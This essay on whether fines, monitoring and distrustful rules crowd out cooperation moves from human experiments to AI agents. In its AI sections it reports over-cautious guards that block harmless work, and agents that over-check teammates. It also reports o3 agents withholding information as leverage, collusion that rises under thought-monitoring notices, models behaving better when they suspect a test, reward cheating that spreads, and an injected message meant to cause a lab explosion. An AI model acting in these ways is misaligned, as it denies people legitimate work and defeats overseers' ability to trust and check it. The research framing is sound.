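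A sanction can affect even people who take no offence at it, because they may infer from it that many others cheat. *The Signalling Power of Sanctions in Collective Action Problems* (Van der Weele, 2007) describes an experiment in which Colombian farmers drew on a shared resource. Without a rule, they took little more than the amount that was best for the group. When the experimenters introduced monitoring and a fine for taking too much, the farmers took more. Taxpayers seem to reason in a similar way. In Minnesota, letters warning of more audits had mixed results, while letters explaining that cheating was rarer than most people believed raised reported income.

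These reactions may be temporary, or they may change what people want. Hwang and Bowles suggest imagining a group that has grown used to the high bonus in Irlenbusch and Ruchala's experiment and then plays without one. If its members go back to contributing 37 units, the bonus had only changed how they saw the situation, but if they contribute 25, it had made them more selfish. The Haifa parents did not go back to their earlier behavior within four weeks, but this could reflect a lasting change in their beliefs about the penalty or in their motives.

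### What people infer from a low sanction

Van der Weele turns the inference about other people into a model. The population consists of egoists, who are knaves, and conditional cooperators, who prefer to cooperate if their partner does. In the registry game, suppose that conditional cooperators value mutual cooperation at one unit more than its payoff, which makes it worth 3 to them instead of 2. Anyone who defects suffers a sanction g. If a conditional cooperator thinks that the partner will cooperate with probability p, then

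cooperating is worth 3p

defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) − g

so cooperating is the better choice when p is at least 1 − g. An egoist gains 1 by defecting whatever the partner does, and cooperates only if g is at least 1. A small sanction can therefore be enough for conditional cooperators who trust each other, but only a large one works on egoists.

The government knows what share of the population are conditional cooperators, but citizens don't, and at first they consider every share equally likely. They know that a government facing many egoists would choose the full sanction of 1, so when they see a low sanction, they conclude that most people are cooperative.

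Suppose the government gains 100 if a pair cooperates, and the full sanction costs it 78. It does best to use the full sanction when fewer than 60 per cent of people are conditional cooperators. Citizens can therefore infer from a low sanction that the share is between 60 and 100 per cent. Conditional cooperators then put their chance of meeting another at about 82 per cent, so a sanction of 0.18, which costs the government only 14, is enough to make them cooperate.

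If the true share is 80 per cent, 64 per cent of pairs consist of two conditional cooperators. The low sanction then yields 64 − 14 = 50, whereas the full sanction, which makes everybody cooperate, yields 100 − 78 = 22. A government that treated everyone as an egoist would lose 28. Van der Weele's general formula for the loss is

B × (s² − x²)

where B is the gain from cooperation, s is the share of conditional cooperators and x is the share above which the low sanction is better.

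The loss is large only if enforcement is expensive and cooperative people are common. If cooperation were worth 2.5 times the cost of the full sanction, x would be 80 per cent and the loss in this example would vanish. Van der Weele cites experiments in which about 55 per cent of subjects were conditional cooperators and 25 per cent were free riders. In the model, x is at least 48 per cent whenever cooperation is worth at least the cost of the full sanction. With 55 per cent conditional cooperators, treating everyone as an egoist would therefore waste at most 7 per cent of B. If the remaining subjects were also counted as conditional cooperators, since they often acted like them, the waste could reach about a third of B.

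In the model, high sanctions force everyone to comply, so they don't reduce cooperation in the dealings they cover. But they damage trust, and people who have concluded that most others are egoists may stop cooperating where nobody is checking, or after the government lifts the sanction. The government may then need sanctions in more and more areas.

The model works only if the government knows more about the population than citizens do and conditional cooperators expect each other to cooperate. If they expect each other to defect, the government has to use the full sanction however many of them there are. What citizens infer from a sanction also depends on how officials explain it. In an experiment that van der Weele cites, people trusted other taxpayers less when a statement about stricter detection also mentioned 100 billion dollars in uncollected tax.

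### When crowding out calls for larger incentives

Bowles and Hwang show that a policymaker who knows about crowding out should often pay people more, not less as Titmuss's argument suggests. Suppose a town wants a certain share of its residents to take ten hours of first-aid training, and the least willing resident it needs would take part only if they gained 6 more per hour. A planner who ignores crowding out offers a subsidy of 6. If each unit of subsidy destroys a quarter of a unit of goodwill, the resident gains only 0.75 from each unit, and the town has to offer 6 ÷ 0.75 = 8. If each unit destroys half a unit, the subsidy has to be 12. If it destroys a whole unit or more, no subsidy can work and the town should offer none.

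The answer changes when the planner wants the best overall result rather than a fixed target. If harm rises rapidly as a shortage grows, as when too few people are vaccinated, the weaker effect of each unit of subsidy is a reason to pay more. If every additional contribution is worth about the same, the planner should pay less, because the subsidy buys fewer contributions.

Hwang and Bowles also consider the goodwill lost through the mere presence of an incentive. This loss, too, can justify a larger payment, since a planner who pays anything has to make up for it. Similarly, enforcement may work worst at moderate levels. Bohnet, Frey and Steffen Huck modelled people whose preferences adapt over time and tested the predictions in a laboratory. People kept their contracts when enforcement was weak or strong but not when it was moderate. Weak enforcement increased trustworthiness, while moderate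 enforcement reduced it and was too weak to make up for the loss.

### How large the loss has to be

Goodin (2000), in *Trusting individuals versus trusting institutions*, accepts that Hume is right if good people stay good whatever the rules, because enforcement then increases compliance with contracts. He uses a simplified model to ask how far enforcement would have to demoralise people before a society did better by trusting them to keep their word.

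An invented example shows how to calculate such a limit. Suppose 80 per cent of a population are knights who comply 95 per cent of the time, and 20 per cent are knaves who comply 20 per cent of the time. Overall compliance is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 20 = 80 per cent. Enforcement raises the knaves' compliance to 90 per cent, which adds 14 points to the total. It is therefore worthwhile, leaving aside its cost, unless the knights' compliance falls below 77.5 per cent. The limit depends heavily on how many knaves there are:

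| Share of knaves | Compliance without enforcement | Fall in knights' compliance that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91% | 4 points |
| 10% | 88% | 8 points |
| 20% | 80% | 17.5 points |
| 40% | 65% | 47 points |

If 5% of the population are knaves, a small loss of goodwill among the knights is enough to make enforcement backfire. If 40% are knaves, the loss would have to halve the knights' compliance for enforcement to backfire.

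Knights who merely turned into knaves would still comply 90 per cent of the time, because the incentives would work on them as they did on the converted doctors in Le Grand's hospital. To fall below that, to 77.5 per cent, knights would have to resent the rules enough to break them at their own expense, as some sellers did in Hart's experiment with flexible contracts.

Conversions of knights into knaves do matter, as they did in the hospital, if enforcers can check only part of what people do. If they can check half, knaves comply 90 per cent of the time in that half and 20 per cent in the rest, an average of 55 per cent, so enforcement raises total compliance by only 7 points. Enforcement then backfires if knights' compliance falls below about 86 per cent, which happens if 22 per cent of them turn into knaves. Crowding out is therefore most dangerous where contracts are incomplete, and a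 platform that can verify every download risks little by being strict.

### Whether politics makes its own knaves

Some political theorists reach the opposite conclusion from Frey. They argue that politics turns people into knaves whatever the constitution, so a trusting one cannot preserve their virtue. They cite pressures such as the temptation to pander to voters' mistaken beliefs. They also claim that politicians are more likely to become virtuous under strict constraints than without them, which would mean that a designer who wants good politicians should assume that they are knaves.

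Frey proposed that citizens check politicians by overturning laws in referendums and forcing votes on new ones, instead of relying on devices such as a second chamber. The dispute is therefore partly about who should check politicians.

The claim that politics corrupts is plausible for people who compete for power, and it fits Brennan and Buchanan's expectation that the wrong people will seek office. It offers much less support for strict rules in ordinary life, because blood donors and parents at a day-care centre are not competing for power. The experiments on incentives make it harder to defend the claim that constraints teach virtue. If a fine taught parents to be punctual, they should have stayed punctual after it ended, but in Haifa they were late more often than before the fine. The online respondents returned to their old answers. Those fines were small and lasted weeks at most, whereas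 a constitution can shape a politician's habits over a whole career.

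## What distrustful rules cost among AI agents

The evidence about people may not carry over to AI agents, because a language model has no career over which a constitution could shape its habits. Distrustful rules can still do harm without changing any agent's disposition. Monitoring takes computation and time, false alarms block useful work, and wary agents keep information to themselves. The rules may also crowd out goodwill, so that agents cooperate less where nobody is checking.

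### The price of supervision

*AgentBouncer* (2026) measured the extra cost and time of supervising an agent that repairs software. Whenever the agent's tools attempt a sensitive operation on the computer, a second language model decides whether to allow it. The table compares this system with three other defences, each measured against the same agent without supervision.

| Defence | Model decisions per task | Extra cost | Extra time |
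|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSentinel | 63.7 | 364% | 356% |
| AgentBouncer | 7.8 | 38% | 79% |
| LlamaGuard-Prompt | 1 | negligible | negligible |
| AgentSpec (fixed rules) | 0 | none | minimal |

The overhead depends mainly on how often a language model has to make a judgment. AgentBouncer could rely on these judgments less often by approving or banning more operations in advance, but its designers worry that this would fit the system too closely to known attacks.

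AgentBouncer's supervision is cheap, adding 0.36 cents per task, so it is worth the fee if it prevents one loss of 3,600 dollars in every million tasks. The delay, from 60 seconds to 108, may matter more when other agents are waiting for the result. Supervision can even save money. *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (2025) added a supervisor that cut down the excess material a team of agents had to read. The supervisor used about 15 per cent as much text as the whole team had used without it, but total use still fell by 36 per cent. Those savings came from looking for waste, though, and a supervisor that looks for dishonesty does not produce them.

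False alarms can do more harm than the monitoring itself. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), an agent without a guard completed 62 per cent of a set of safe physical tasks. One guard wrongly flagged 27 per cent of safe plans, and completion fell to 45 per cent. Another raised false alarms less than 3 per cent of the time, and completion fell only to 59 per cent. The slowest guard made the agent take 20 times as long.

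Agents also tend to give up when a guard stops them. *AgentGuard* (2026) prevented abnormal actions in 129 runs of a coding agent, and in 100 of those the agent still finished all its harmless work. But 55 runs lost useful work, 26 of them without any gain in safety. A strict rule does less damage if it covers the whole task. *SkillGuard* (2026) blocks every operation not on a list of permissions, yet two of the three agents it tested completed as many tasks as before and the third only slightly fewer. Losses can arise when the list omits something the agent legitimately needs, which is again the problem of incomplete contracts. The over-cautious catch limits that agents set for themselves in the fishery cause the same kind of loss.

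### Checking teammates

Agents in a team can also check one another too much. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured this with a game in which four agents each know one part of the four-part password they need to escape. An agent can pay a coin to check a teammate's part, or volunteer a complete password. A wrong password kills the volunteer, but if nobody volunteers, the game eliminates an agent at random. Three agents ran on the model under test, and the fourth followed a script.

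When the fourth agent was always right, models that remembered earlier games learned to check less. GPT-5.1 went from 2.8 checks a game to 0.4, and Claude Opus 4.6 from 4.9 to 1.3, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still checked almost six times a game. In games where the fourth agent sometimes failed, 44 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents survived, compared with 84 per cent of GPT-5.1 agents. Nearly all the Flash deaths came from rounds where nobody volunteered.

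Chen concludes that requiring agents to check as much as possible is not a safety policy. That holds for a game that penalizes delay, and Flash is a smaller model that may check too much and decide badly. Constant checking could be the better choice where delay is harmless and a missed error does serious damage. Trust also carries risks. In *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), agents running on Llama-3-8B succeeded at 71 per cent of tasks under high trust and 22 per cent under none, but more trusting agents also disclosed more information than their tasks required.

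### Help that costs the helper nothing

Some agents withhold information even when no rule gives them a reason to be wary. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models, most of them from 2025, by having ten copies of each model work together for 20 rounds. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four of the 100 pieces of information spread among the agents. A public directory showed who held what. Agents could request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as often as they liked. A sender kept its own copy and neither gained nor lost by sending. The prompt told every agent to cooperate and to maximise the revenue of the whole system.

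In a single exchange of this kind a knave would be indifferent, and an agent with any λ above zero would share. A simple program that always asked, shared and submitted completed 204 tasks. To separate unwillingness from incompetence, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. The table gives each model's output as a percentage of the program's:

| Model | Normal play | Software makes all requests | Software shares everything requested |
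|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

The researchers conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5 mini understood the game but withheld information. The evidence is strongest for o3. About 39 per cent of its private notes mentioned withholding, leverage or putting its own tasks first, and one of its agents called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote no such notes. An agent that expects others to trade may gain by holding back, so o3 could have been selfish without being spiteful.

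The evidence of deliberate withholding is weaker for o3-mini. In normal play it answered 95 per cent of requests, and almost none of its notes mentioned withholding. When software made the requests, its output fell by two-thirds and it submitted only 61 per cent of the tasks it could complete, so some of its failure was incompetence.

The researchers then tried three remedies. One was an explicit protocol of three short instructions: request what you need, send what others request, and submit as soon as you can. Another paid the sender 1,000 fictional dollars per piece, a tenth of the value of a task. The last hid other agents' revenue, public notices and the agent's own earlier notes. The table shows how much each remedy changed the number of completed tasks:

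| Model | Explicit protocol | Payment for sharing | Hidden information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2% | +1% | +1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +6% | −5% | −15% |
| o3-mini | +25% | +20% | +29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +78% | +47% | +26% |
| GPT-5 mini | +99% | +75% | +49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +21% | +10% | +4% |
| o3 | +83% | +191% | +22% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | +64% | +20% | +114% |

The protocol cost nothing and did better than payment for every model except o3. Hiding information helped several weaker models, perhaps because they no longer compared themselves with others, but Claude Sonnet 4 may have been using the public information to coordinate. Hiding information removed three things at once, so the experiment can't show which one mattered.

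Payment did not clearly make agents less willing to help. Only Claude Sonnet 4 showed a possible effect, completing slightly fewer tasks when paid and answering 75 per cent of requests instead of 88. The fall in tasks was well within the variation between runs. The answer rate is also a doubtful measure of willingness to help, because Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by 29 percentage points under the explicit protocol while its output rose.

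o3's jump from 34 tasks to 100 doesn't prove that payment strengthened its own motivation to help, since payment gives even a knave a reason to share. To test that, the researchers would have had to stop paying and see whether o3 kept sharing.

Paying models to share is mostly a waste if they already do. If the pieces were evenly spread at the start, the Gemini 2.5 Pro agents would have needed about 440 pieces from one another to complete their 163 tasks. The bonuses would have cost about 440,000 dollars and produced less than two extra tasks, worth 18,000 dollars. By the same calculation, about 300,000 dollars in bonuses for o3 would have brought in 656,000 dollars in extra revenue.

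### How goodwill could weaken in a language model

Crowding out could reach AI agents through the wording of their prompts, through further training, or through operators' choice of models.

Rules often reach agents as text in their prompts, and text that warns of enemies can make an agent suspicious of everyone. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents and sent one of them a message designed to cause an explosion. Without a defence, the laboratory survived 77 per cent of the time. A general instruction to beware of suspicious messages raised this to 87 per cent, but the share of unusual, harmless requests that agents accepted fell from 87 to 52 per cent. Giving each agent a false memory of having refused a malicious request and warned its colleagues raised survival to 90 per cent, and agents accepted as many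 harmless requests as they did without a defence. The study used older OpenAI models, and ordinary requests would probably have aroused less suspicion than unusual ones. Still, the comparison suggests that an example of what to refuse makes agents less likely to reject harmless requests than a general warning does.

Such suspicion lasts only as long as the text that caused it stays in the agent's context. Using a model doesn't change its weights, so if an operator deletes the warning and starts a new conversation, the agent is in the same state as one that never saw it. The parents in Haifa remembered the fine after it ended, but a model with fixed weights has no such memory unless somebody puts the record back into its prompt. A platform can therefore undo a badly worded rule much more easily than a day-care centre can.

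Memory weakens this protection, and many agents now have it. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) describes personal agents that keep an account, a mailbox and long-term notes. In Chen's game, agents without memory carried nothing from one game to the next, while those with memory stayed wary long after a teammate's mistake. After a single failure in the first game, Claude Opus 4.6 made 2.1 checks a game instead of 1.3, and it spread them across the whole team, including teammates that had made no mistake. Claude models stayed suspicious of a teammate for longer after two failures in a row than after two failures far apart. Chen tested unreliable teammates and not rules, but an agent whose notes record fines and accusations might be similarly guarded in dealings that the fines don't cover. The operator could erase the notes, but would lose any useful experience they contained.

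Training can make a change in an agent's behaviour last even if the agent keeps no notes. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) proposes further training on examples to move a model towards either payoff-maximising or moral preferences, so a similar method could produce knaves or knights. A platform's rules could have this effect by accident if a developer trained a model on the rewards its agents earned there. Su cites evidence that models that learn to cheat for rewards in one setting can misbehave more widely.

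Operators can also change a population by switching from one type of agent to another, without changing any model. Suppose every agent has time for ten jobs and the platform pays all agents the same fee. Knights spend two of the ten on helping others, and knaves spend none. Operators earn the same from both types, so they have no reason to switch. To discourage idleness, the platform then starts paying 1 for each job it can count, which excludes help. Knaves now earn 10 and knights 8. If operators copy success at the rate that Tewolde and colleagues assumed, a population that starts with 90 per cent knights has a majority of knaves after 11 steps. Someone who measured only average behaviour would see helping decline, although no individual agent had changed its behaviour.

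### Rewards, threats and surveillance notices

Language models learn from human writing about rewards and punishments, so they may react to the words even when no money changes hands. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), Nahum, Sklar and colleagues tested five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on about 1,300 tasks. The models rated their motivation for each task from 0 to 100. In separate sessions they chose between pairs of tasks, and the tasks they chose had received ratings 12 points higher on average. The ratings also correlated modestly with the quality of the models' work, as judged by a language model.

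The researchers then put one of ten short statements before each task. An offer of $1,000 or a threat of punishment raised models' reported motivation and made them more likely to choose that task, but it did not reliably improve their work. For most models, the threat of losing money raised effort more than the chance to gain it.

Discouraging statements had a more consistent effect. When models read in the prompt that a task was meaningless or that their effort would make no difference, they wrote less and did worse. Telling agents in a rule that nobody expects them to do well might therefore do more harm than mentioning a fine.

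More recently, Su tested two models on 60 tasks with checkable results and found that incentive wording had no detectable effect on success across 240 runs. Giving agents more computing resources raised success on the hardest tasks from 60 to 100 per cent, at almost five times the cost. Wording may influence which task a model prefers without improving its ability to do it.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing crowding out in *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*. Five models played 104 simulated people and rated how willing those people were to do things such as volunteer, donate and recycle. Adding a compulsory rule to the prompt raised willingness most consistently, while payment had mixed effects. For recycling, some policies made some models slightly less willing, and the researchers suggest the policies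 may have provoked resistance or weakened intrinsic motivation. But willingness to recycle was already high, so scores had more room to fall than to rise. The models were also imitating people, so they may have reproduced what people have written about such policies.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) found that telling agents that someone would monitor their behaviour or thoughts generally reduced collusion only marginally. In one case, an agent whose prompt hinted at collusion colluded significantly more when told that someone would monitor its thoughts. That could be a reaction to distrust, but the notice may also have drawn the agent's attention to collusion.

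### The missing experiment

All these studies compare prompts that contain a rule with prompts that don't. No published experiment seems to introduce a fine, a control or a surveillance notice for a cooperative model and then remove it. Researchers have run experiments like this on people for decades. The MIT Press Reader's *If You Pay a Mouse To Eat a Cookie* describes the usual design, in which researchers pay some participants for an enjoyable task, stop paying them, and compare them with participants who were never paid. Systematic reviews of these experiments disagree about whether payment crowds out interest, so it isn't obvious how AI agents would respond.

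A suitable experiment would have four groups of agents play the same game in three stages:

| Group | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | No fine | No fine | No fine |
| Rule kept | No fine | Fine, justified by the risk of cheating | Same fine |
| Rule removed | No fine | Fine, justified by the risk of cheating | No fine |
| Neutral reason, then removed | No fine | Same fine, justified by the cost of the shared resource | No fine |

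The game should include something the fine doesn't cover, such as hidden effort, because a drop in goodwill would show up there first. The prompt should not tell agents to maximise their own points, or the experiment would measure obedience to that instruction. The model must also cooperate often enough at the start for a decline to be detectable.

If the third group cooperated less than the first in stage 3, the rule would have had a lasting effect. If the fourth group matched the first, the expression of distrust would be the likely cause. If cooperation fell equally in the third and fourth groups, the cause would be the fine itself, perhaps because agents came to see a favour as something they could buy. This comparison follows Perrault and Wilder's recommendation to change something that doesn't affect the strategic incentives and see whether behaviour changes anyway.

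As in van der Weele's model, a warning about cheats could also lead agents that cooperate only with cooperators to stop cooperating, even if their goodwill hasn't weakened. The experimenters could prevent this by showing every group the same record of its partner's conduct. They should also tell the agents clearly in stage 3 that the fine has ended and nothing has replaced it, since beliefs about the penalty may explain what happened in Haifa.

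A fine also has to matter to the agent. Perrault and Wilder point out that nobody knows what models want. They suggest either relying on a model's willingness to play along with fictional credits or training it to value them.

Each group should play once with memory and once without. A group without memory should return to its starting point in stage 3, apart from chance, so any lasting difference would suggest a mistake in the set-up. A further version could retrain the model on its stage 2 records and then test it without memory. The experiment would need just under 400 independent runs per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in cooperation from 60 to 50 per cent, which would be inexpensive to run with language models.

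The same design could test the effects of surveillance. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) varied only the notice in the prompt. In one condition, agents read that researchers were their audience but were not monitoring them. Using that condition for the third stage would separate the effect of being watched from the effect of having been watched earlier.

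## Screening first and punishing in steps

Until somebody runs such an experiment, nobody can be sure that distrustful rules have lasting effects on AI agents. A designer can still prefer rules that would do little damage if such effects exist. The philosopher Philip Pettit worked out a sequence of steps for this purpose in *Institutional Design and Rational Choice* (1996) and later works, though he was writing about people.

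### Designing for people who already comply

Pettit calls the method behind Hume's maxim deviant-centred design. Designers choose rewards and penalties strong enough to move the most selfish person, and apply them to everybody. *Exploring Mechanisms of Institutional Design which Promote Compliance* (Tena-Sánchez, 2011) illustrates how this can backfire with a reader in a public library who is briefly tempted to steal a book. Most readers dismiss the idea without estimating their chance of getting away with it, but a heavy new penalty may prompt them to start estimating it. In Pettit's own example, a worker who has to watch the clock because lateness brings severe penalties becomes more aware of chances to slack unnoticed. An AI agent whose prompt lists the penalties for cheating might react similarly, since the list also names ways to cheat.

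Harsh sanctions may also deter conscientious people from applying for a job, while very large rewards attract people who care only about money.

Complier-centred design starts from an ordinary person, whom Pettit takes to be generally willing to cooperate but corruptible. It has three steps:

1. Screen people and options before threatening anyone. Lawyers can reject a juror who has a stake in the case, so the court doesn't need penalties harsh enough to keep that juror honest. Screening can also add an option, such as a way to complain.
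2. Use sanctions that don't treat their targets as knaves and, where possible, show trust that people can live up to.
3. Keep severe sanctions for people who repeatedly act as knaves, and design them so that they don't threaten everybody else.

Coates notes in a review that Pettit keeps the economists' assumption of self-interest but counts the wish for social acceptance as part of it. Operators may have that wish, because they are people or companies with reputations, but it is much less certain that their agents have anything like it.

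### Checks before admission

A platform that followed Pettit would begin by deciding which agents to admit. It could check four things:

| Check | What it can show | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The goal that the operator has set | The operator can edit them after admission |
| Model | How the agent is likely to act by default | Updates change the model, and instructions can override its defaults |
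| Operator | Who will pay for any damage | A known cheat can set up a new company |
| Behaviour in a test | Whether the agent cooperates in one situation | Different wording or payoffs can change the result |

Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested, so an agent may behave better in the test than it does afterwards.

A platform could leave the checking to an outside certifier, an option that Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and colleagues discuss in a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Certificate authorities already vouch for the identity of websites and revoke a site's certificate if it breaks security standards. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that these authorities could also certify, for example, that an agent respects legal requirements. They accept that today's certificates cannot validate an agent's behaviour or values, and that a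 platform would also need to confirm that the running agent matches the one the certifier examined.

That match would solve only part of the problem. Software can detect when an operator changes one word of a prompt, but an agent with memory may change its behaviour while its prompt and model stay the same. Even a perfect match proves only that this is the agent the certifier tested, and the test may have been poor.

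Suppose 1,000 agents apply to a platform, 200 of them knaves, and a test rejects 80 per cent of the knaves and 10 per cent of the knights. The platform admits 40 knaves and 720 knights, so knaves fall from 20 per cent of the applicants to about 5 per cent of the members. If operators later turn one in ten of those knights into knaves by editing their prompts, the knaves' share rises to almost 15 per cent. Screening therefore helps, but a platform has to repeat it and cannot rely on it alone.

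Screening the options available to agents is more dependable than screening the agents themselves. An agent with permission to read a database but not to delete anything cannot delete records, even if its operator later changes its prompt. Platforms can also add options, such as a simple way to request a larger quota, so that an agent with an urgent task has an alternative to breaking the quota rule.

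### Why penalties should rise in steps

For sanctions, Pettit drew on Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which proposes an "enforcement pyramid" for government regulators. An inspector first tries to persuade a company that has broken a rule to comply. If that fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, prosecutes, suspends the company's licence and finally revokes it. Most cases should end with persuasion, at the broad base of the pyramid.

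Starting gently suits companies with different motives. A company that wants to obey the law resents an inspector who treats it as a cheat. A purely profit-seeking company does best to cooperate if the regulator punishes it for breaking the rules and forgives it once it complies. This is tit-for-tat, in which the regulator cooperates first and then copies the company's last move. The regulator can do this without knowing which kind of company it is dealing with, which was also Le Grand's aim.

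A gentle first response works only if tougher ones can follow. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Chester Bowles, who estimated from his experience at the US Office of Price Administration during the Second World War that 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule and 5 per cent would try to evade it. The other 75 per cent would probably obey, but only if the threat to punish the dishonest 5 per cent was credible.

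A drastic penalty is not a credible threat when it is the only one available. A regulator that can only take a television station off the air can hardly do so for a small offence, and the station knows this. Intermediate penalties give the regulator a response it can use. Raising the penalty in steps also removes the advantage of delay, because a firm that can bargain over its compliance may otherwise prefer to wait.

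Friendly inspectors also learn more. In Braithwaite's fieldwork, safety directors at coal mines and nursing directors at care homes took inspectors aside to point out dangers that head office had refused to pay to fix. An operator might hand over its agent's logs if the first report of a fault brought help instead of a fine. But the evidence for the scheme is limited. A study of 96 Australian regulators identified a group that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them, and its data could not show whether this group achieved more than the other regulators.

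The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found similar scales of punishment in communities that had long managed their own fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. In *Understanding Institutional Diversity* (2005), she calls them graduated sanctions. A first offence brings a small penalty, and repeated or serious offences bring larger ones. The users watch one another, or appoint monitors who answer to them.

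The first penalty is often too small to make cheating unprofitable, but the offender learns that somebody noticed, and everyone else learns that cheats get caught. This matters to the conditional cooperators in van der Weele's model, because a small fine for one known offender suggests that few people get away with cheating. A public log of warnings might reassure AI agents that reciprocate, such as Claude Opus 4.6 in Affonso's tests.

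### An agent that exceeds its quota

Suppose a registry allows each agent 100 units of downloads a day. Its servers add up their counts only overnight, so they cannot block an excess as it happens, and they miss half of the cases. Taking 50 extra units is worth 50 to the operator. The registry responds in steps:

| Times the registry has caught the agent | Response |
|---|---|
| 1 | Notice to the operator, no charge |
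| 2 | Charge of 50 |
| 3 | Charge of 150 |
| 4 | Suspension, then removal |

An agent may lose its local copies in a crash and download everything again. If the registry notices, it sends the operator a message that treats the downloads as a fault, explains how to restore the copies and offers a larger quota on request. A knight fixes the fault and is not penalized.

A knave ignores the notice and keeps exceeding the quota. Each excess gains it 50 and the registry catches half of them, so on average it gains 100 before the notice arrives and another 100 before the first charge, which is 50. The next charge would be 150, so a further excess would lose it 25 on average, and it stops with a total gain of 150. A flat fine of 100 from the first offence would have been just enough to deter the knave, but the operator whose agent had crashed might have had to pay it too.

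The steps work only if the record lasts. If the registry wiped it after a quiet month, the knave could collect another 150 each time. Ayres and Braithwaite borrow the political precept "forgive but never forget" from Goodin, which here means treating the operator kindly again while keeping the record.

An agent can escape this record by changing its name. If new names are free, the knave takes one after each notice, gains 100 on average every time and never pays a charge. Changing names stops being worthwhile when a new name costs 150, the whole gain from a fresh start. The registry could ask for a deposit of that amount and return it to operators who leave with a clean record, so a knight would lose only the use of the money for a while.

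Persuasion, the gentlest step, also works less well when agents can discard their names. Pettit (2004), in *Trust, Reliance and the Internet*, explains that openly relying on people can give them a reason to prove reliable, because they want to keep the good opinion that the trust expresses. An agent that is about to change its name lacks this reason, because the good opinion will not follow it to the new name.

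For these reasons, and because a fine can hurt only the operator, the charges and the record should usually attach to the operator. The operator can repair the agent, rewrite its prompt or replace its model. Keeping one record per operator also prevents an operator with 20 agents from collecting the knave's 150 20 separate times. A deposit still works if the operator is a shell company or out of reach of the courts, because the registry already holds the money.

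Suspending the agent itself is a useful supplement. Closing a nursing home upsets its residents and ends its workers' jobs, which is partly why regulators hesitate to do it. Switching off an agent that downloads packages usually harms only its operator, so a platform can suspend an agent earlier, and threaten to do so more credibly, than a government can close a nursing home.

### One cooperative agent in a team

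Besides removing knaves, a platform could add knights. In *You Only Align Once* (May 2026), Hsing, Zheng and colleagues tested whether one cooperative agent could change the others by talking to them. Two teams of five agents played ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, each team discussed what to do and then voted. Each team gained 3 points if both cooperated and lost 3 if both defected. If only one defected, it gained 6 and the other lost 6. Three of the rounds had higher stakes, up to ten times the usual.

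The researchers had a larger model, Kimi K2, play 10,000 games and kept examples in which it cooperated and gave principled reasons based on the welfare of both teams. They trained Qwen3-14B, a small model with downloadable weights, on these examples and called the result a seed agent. The other members of the team were untrained copies of Qwen3-14B. To find out whether the seeds' arguments mattered, the researchers also ran a version in which seeds could state their vote but not explain it:

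| Seeds in a team of five | Cooperation with discussion | Cooperation when seeds could only state their vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.8% | not applicable |
| 1 | 62% | 38% |
| 2 | 82% | 44% |
| 3 | 89% | 50% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% |

Part of the effect remained when the researchers replaced the seeds with untrained agents. Cooperation fell from 92.6 to 64.3 per cent in teams that had had one seed, and from 100 to 82.5 per cent in teams that had had three. Hsing and colleagues point out that the remaining agents could still see the previous round's result, so they may have been responding to it rather than following a norm they had adopted.

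The figure for a single seed probably overstates the effect of cooperative training, because an agent trained on general reasoning problems instead also raised cooperation, from 25 to 41 per cent, although adding more such agents did not help. The effect of one seed also varied between stories with the same payoffs. In one set of runs, it raised cooperation from 38 to 80 per cent in a story about sharing computer chips, but only from 32 to 36 per cent in one about a trade war.

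Seeds had much less influence where agents dealt with one another in pairs. In a simulated economy of 100 agents, about 35 per cent of trades between untrained agents succeeded without seeds, compared with 30 per cent when seeds made up two-fifths of the population and 38 per cent when they made up half. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent usually deal in private, so a few knights in a marketplace might change little. They could do more in a team or a public forum, where everyone hears the same argument.

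Persuasion also spread defection. When the researchers put a seed trained to argue for defecting in a team of Llama agents, the team's cooperation rate fell from 62 to 13 per cent. Screening is therefore especially important for teams that discuss their decisions, because one persuasive knave can lead the others to defect. Hsing and colleagues acknowledge that spreading cooperation can also do harm if the agents cooperate at someone else's expense. A seed among sellers, for example, might teach them to keep prices high.

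### Agents that uphold shared norms

Hadfield and colleagues want ordinary agents to help with enforcement. They argue that even laws depend on private parties refusing to deal with lawbreakers, as when a retailer drops a supplier for ignoring court orders. If AI agents take over these decisions and look only at price and quality, lawbreakers will lose less business, and people will have less reason to obey the law.

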